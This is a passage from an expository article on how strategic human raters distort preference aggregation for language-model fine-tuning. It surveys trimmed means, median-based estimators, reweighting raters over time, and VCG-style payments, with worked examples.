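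The theorem goes further than the revelation principle, the standard result that a game with dominant strategies can be converted into a strategyproof rule. Target raters have no dominant strategy under averaging, and Nash equilibria don't usually lead to strategyproof rules.

As derived earlier, the regularised Bradley–Terry fit meets both conditions when each target rater cares about the gap on her own comparison. The equivalence therefore also holds for linked comparisons. The three raters who wanted gaps of 2, 1 and 1 around a cycle could state those gaps honestly, and the developer would still return three equal scores.

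When comparisons are linked, no formula for the outcome is known, so the developer has to compute the equilibrium. Hossain and Shah suggest checking every combination in which each rater reports 0, her own value or 1. This can miss the equilibrium, as it would for Eve, whose equilibrium report is 0.8. Letting simulated raters revise their reports one at a time, as described earlier, is usually more reliable.

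Since the outcome is the same, the honest procedure is as inaccurate as the exaggerated one, and its error can be arbitrarily many times that of honest least squares. Hossain and Shah also cite a proof that any strategyproof regression method has, in the worst case, at least twice the squared error of honest least squares. The developer still benefits because raters no longer have to guess what others will report, their labels can't swing from batch to batch, and the developer learns their true opinions. But if raters expected the developer to average those opinions, they would start exaggerating again.

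Other ways of combining reports on a single pair lead to other phantoms. If the learner picks the x that minimises Σ|x_i − x|^p, with p above 1, the j-th phantom is

j^q / (j^q + (n − j)^q), where q = 1/(p − 1).

With p = 2, the jth phantom is at j/n, as under averaging. With p = 1.5 and three raters, the phantoms move from 0.33 and 0.67 to 0.2 and 0.8. As p approaches 1, they approach 0 and 1, and the outcome becomes the median rater's own share.

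### Trimming extreme reports

Figure-skating officials discard the highest and lowest scores before averaging, partly to keep any single judge from swinging the result. A developer could do the same with raters' shares on a pair. In *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) study what strategic participants do when the rule drops the ω highest and ω lowest of n reports (n odd) and averages the rest.

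Ordinary Nash equilibrium predicts almost nothing here. If everyone reports 0.9, a rater who switches to 0.1 only gets her report dropped, so any common report is an equilibrium. Louis and colleagues therefore look for strong equilibria, in which no group of raters can all gain by changing their reports together. These exist for every set of targets and all give the same outcome, the median of the raters' own shares and the phantoms

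(j − ω)/(n − 2ω), for j = 1, …, n − 1,

with negative values replaced by 0 and values above 1 replaced by 1. Unless the developer drops everything except the median report, each rater below the outcome still reports 0 and each rater above it still reports 1.

Exaggeration still works under a trimmed mean because an extreme report affects which reports are kept. If five raters report 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, dropping one from each end leaves 0, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.33. If one of the raters at 1 moves to 0.5, the remaining reports are 0, 0 and 0.5, and the average falls to 0.17.

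In an example from Louis and colleagues, five participants have targets of 0, 0, 0.3, 0.36 and 1. The last column shows the equilibrium outcomes converted to reward gaps.

| Reports dropped at each end | Phantoms | Outcome if honest | Equilibrium outcome | Equilibrium gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.332 | 0.36 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 0.22 | 0.333 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.85 |

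When raters report honestly, trimming can move the outcome in either direction. In equilibrium, more trimming never moves the outcome closer to one half or further from the median participant's target. A developer who trims strategic raters' reports to keep reward gaps moderate will therefore get larger gaps, although the same response still has the higher reward.

Policy raters also keep reporting 0 or 1, so trimming can remove a minority's reports entirely. If eight of ten raters prefer A, averaging gives a reward gap of 1.39. Dropping the two highest and two lowest reports removes both dissenters. The remaining six reports all favor A, so the Bradley–Terry model has no finite fit.

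Louis and colleagues tested the theory with 135 students at the University of Cyprus, who played about 80 rounds in groups of five. In every round, each student chose a whole number from 1 to 100 and earned more the closer the group's outcome was to a target, which changed from round to round. The outcome was the mean of the group's numbers for one third of the students, the mean without the highest and lowest numbers for another third, and the median for the rest.

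Most choices under both the plain mean and the trimmed mean were at one of the extremes. Under the plain mean, the outcome was on average 4.6 points from the equilibrium and 8.5 points from what honest choices would have given. Under the trimmed mean, these distances were 6.3 and 9.4 points. As the theory predicts, the outcome's distance from the median participant's target fell from 17.0 points under the plain mean to 13.3 under the trimmed mean and 2.3 under the median.

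Trimming made participants only slightly more honest. Their choices were 20.3 points from their own targets under the plain mean and 19.5 under the trimmed mean, a difference that was not statistically significant. Under the median, the distance was 12.5 points, and only 2.8 for the participant in the middle, whose choice usually decided the outcome. Participants could find the equilibrium more easily because they knew everyone's target and could watch the other choices change on screen before time ran out. Raters would have neither advantage, so in practice they might label more honestly under trimming than the participants in Cyprus did.

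### The limit on strategyproof rules

Medians work for target raters because their preferences on a pair are single-peaked. Policy raters choosing among three or more responses can rank them in any order, and ensuring honesty then sacrifices much more welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof method with k raters can guarantee more than 1/k of the highest achievable mean reward.

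The proof treats an election as a labelling problem in which each candidate is a response and each voter is a rater. Each rater values her first choice at 1, her second at slightly less than 1, and the others at almost nothing, with the small differences following her ranking. A strategyproof labelling method would then also be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic voting rule with at least three possible winners can be strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, which always elects one particular voter's favourite.

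Suppose the dictator's favourite is everybody else's last choice, and her second choice is everybody else's favourite. The method then picks a response with a total reward of about 1, even though another has a total of almost k. The only other possibility is a method that always picks from the same two responses, which does even worse when nobody likes either.

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the result to methods that randomise. In their example, each rater has a different favourite, but all share the same second choice, which is by far the best response in total. They argue that a strategyproof method must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules confined to two responses, so it will rarely pick the shared response. This overlooks some strategyproof lotteries, such as drawing a rater at random and tossing a coin between her top two responses. No rater could gain by lying, and the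 shared response would win half the time. The rule would still fail if the shared response were every rater's third choice and each rater valued her top three almost equally, so changing the example in this way preserves the limit against it.

The limit doesn't apply to the equilibrium of a rule that rewards misreporting. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite worth 1 to them, a shared second choice worth 0.99, and no interest in the other responses. The developer uses the pooled fit with β = 2, equally frequent comparisons and an original model that gives each response equally often. By the formulas used earlier, one equilibrium is for all ten raters to mark the shared response over everything else, including their own favourites. A rater who deviated would raise the other nine favourites almost as much as her own. In this equilibrium, the model always gives the best response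 because every rater misreports.

### Taking the median of separately fitted models

To avoid the limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the developer's policies. A rater's reward is again a weighted sum of d known features of the response. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, fits a separate set of weights to each rater's labels by maximum likelihood and forms a region of plausible weights around each fit. For every way of choosing one set of weights from each rater's region, it takes the median weight on each feature across raters. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward over these medians.

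The restriction is that the average feature values achievable by a policy must form a hyperrectangle. Each average then has its own range, and the developer can raise or lower one without changing the others. Three responses with independent scores break this assumption because their probabilities must add up to 1, so giving one response more often means giving another less often. The assumption therefore excludes the elections behind the 1/k limit.

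When each feature can vary independently within a fixed range and the weights are known exactly, the best policy sets a feature to the top of its range if its median weight is positive and to the bottom if it is negative. With an odd number of raters, this is a majority vote on each feature. A rater who wants more of a feature gains nothing by overstating how much she wants, and claiming to want less of it can only hurt her.

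Real labels are noisy, and an estimation error can flip the sign of a median. The algorithm is therefore only approximately strategyproof. If each rater labels N comparisons, the most that rater i can gain by misreporting is, with probability at least 1 − δ, a constant times

κ_i · √((d + log(k/δ))/N),

where κ_i is smaller the better her comparisons cover all the policies that the developer might choose. Four times as many labels halve this bound.

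Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound the welfare loss when every rater plays a weakly dominant strategy. With the same probability, mean reward falls short of its maximum by at most

C · √(d·log(k/δ)/k) + C′ · k · √((d + log(k/δ))/N) · κ*,

where C and C′ are constants and κ* measures how well the raters' comparisons cover the best policy. The first term reflects the difference between a median and a mean, and shrinks as raters join. The second reflects estimation error and contains a factor of k, so doubling the number of raters calls for roughly four times as many labels from each to keep it from growing.

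The first term is too optimistic for lopsided populations. The proof treats raters' weights as random draws and relies on their median approaching their mean as the number of raters grows. This happens when the distribution is symmetric but may not happen otherwise. Suppose 60% of raters give a feature a weight of −0.5, 40% give it a weight of 1, and the developer can set the feature anywhere from −1 to 1. The mean weight is 0.1, so setting the feature to 1 gives the highest mean reward, 0.1. But the median weight is −0.5, so the algorithm sets the feature to −1 and mean reward is −0.1, however many raters there are. Even with honest reporting, a mild majority beats a minority with more at stake, as also happens with exaggerated labels on a single pair.

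### Reweighting raters over time

Hao and Duan keep the average but let each rater's weight depend on her record. After each round the platform finds out which response in each pair turned out to be better, and records 1 for the first response or 0 for the second. It then multiplies a rater's weight by

1 − α · (her mean squared error in that round),

where α is a small positive number. A rater who believes that the first response will win with probability p, and reports x, expects a squared error of (x − p)² + p(1 − p). This is smallest at x = p, so a rater who wants as much weight as possible reports her belief.

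Whether raters benefit from reporting truthfully depends on the exact formula for updating their weights. Hao and Duan (2026) prove in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* that Hedge, a popular method that multiplies weights by e^(−η·error), rewards exaggeration. Under Hedge, a rater whose belief is above one half does better by reporting a higher value than they believe.

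They evaluate their own rule by its regret, the platform's total squared error minus that of the best single rater. With n raters and T rounds, regret is at most 3√(T·ln(n)/2), so the average per round tends to zero. Reporting 0.5 for every pair gives an error of 0.25 per round, and with 100 raters the bound on average regret falls below that only after about 330 rounds, or more than six years of weekly updates. The rule did better in their simulations than the bound guarantees. With five raters, the most accurate one had over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds. When the platform could hear from only one rater per round, its probability of choosing the most accurate one was near 80% after 2,500 rounds.

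When raters' reports affect their weight in later rounds, whether they report honestly depends on what they want. A target rater cares about the fitted gap. In the last round, her report can't affect her future weight, so she exaggerates exactly as she would under plain averaging. In earlier rounds, she has to weigh her current influence against her future influence.

The platform must also be able to observe the right answer afterwards. In the 2024 paper, it learns the answer from customers' experience with the trained model. The follow-up is about questions of fact, such as whether a road is congested or a radio channel is idle, which platforms can later check against road sensors or acknowledgement packets sent over the channel. Hao and Duan say that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks have no such check. Where a check exists but is wrong with probability at most ε, a rater's best report differs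 from her belief by at most ε, and average regret grows by at most 2ε.

On questions of taste, the scheme rewards raters for predicting customers' preferences rather than honestly reporting their own. Suppose 70% of customers prefer A on every pair. One rater reports her own preference, 0.2, and another reports 0.7, her prediction for customers. With α = 0.2, the first rater's expected weight after 50 rounds is about a fifteenth of the second's. A rater who wants influence will therefore report what she thinks customers like. This may suit a developer who wants to please the average customer, but raters from a minority can then keep their weight only by hiding their views.

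### Paying raters for the effect of their reports

The remaining option is to charge raters for their influence. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) let raters report probabilities over answers. Each rater wants the pooled probabilities to be close to her own, as a target rater does, but also takes into account what she is charged for taking part. The paper sets these charges so that each rater does best by reporting honestly.

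A single rater can manipulate a rule that takes the lowest probability any rater gives to each answer, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, if there are two answers and one rater gives A a probability of 0.6 while all the others give it 0.2, honest reports produce 1/3. If the first rater reports 13/15 instead, the rule produces her target of 0.6, however many raters disagree.

In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider groups that each report a whole reward model. The provider trains one language model to maximise the groups' total reward, minus a penalty for diverging from the original model. They prove that without payments, a group that sees some value in every response, but values some more than others, can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite. To prevent this, they extend the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves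 payment, which charges each group for the loss its report causes the others.

To see how such payments work in a simplified case, suppose that one unit of reward is worth one dollar to everyone in the earlier pool, where four raters each have a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of A and a fifth has a gap of 2.94 in favour of B. The developer asks for these gaps and picks the response with the higher total, which is B. The fifth rater pays $1.62, which is what the others lose by not getting A, and she is still $1.32 better off than with A. If one of the four overstated her gap by enough to make A win, she would owe $1.73 for a change worth $0.41 to her.

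Unlike medians and trimming, this rule finds the response with the highest mean reward, because willingness to pay reveals how strongly people prefer a response, which comparisons leave out. But it assumes that a dollar means the same to everyone. In the earlier college-admissions chatbot example, students from poor families might care most about grant information and still be unable to outbid the rest.

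Sun and colleagues have in mind customers such as hospitals or company departments, which share a fine-tuned model and have to split its cost anyway. But raters are usually paid. A developer could deduct the charges from a fixed fee without changing anyone's incentives, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical, and Hao and Duan point to complicated billing and the cost of settling every query with mobile users. In a large pool, most charges would be tiny because a single rater seldom changes the outcome much, and collecting them could easily cost more than they bring in.
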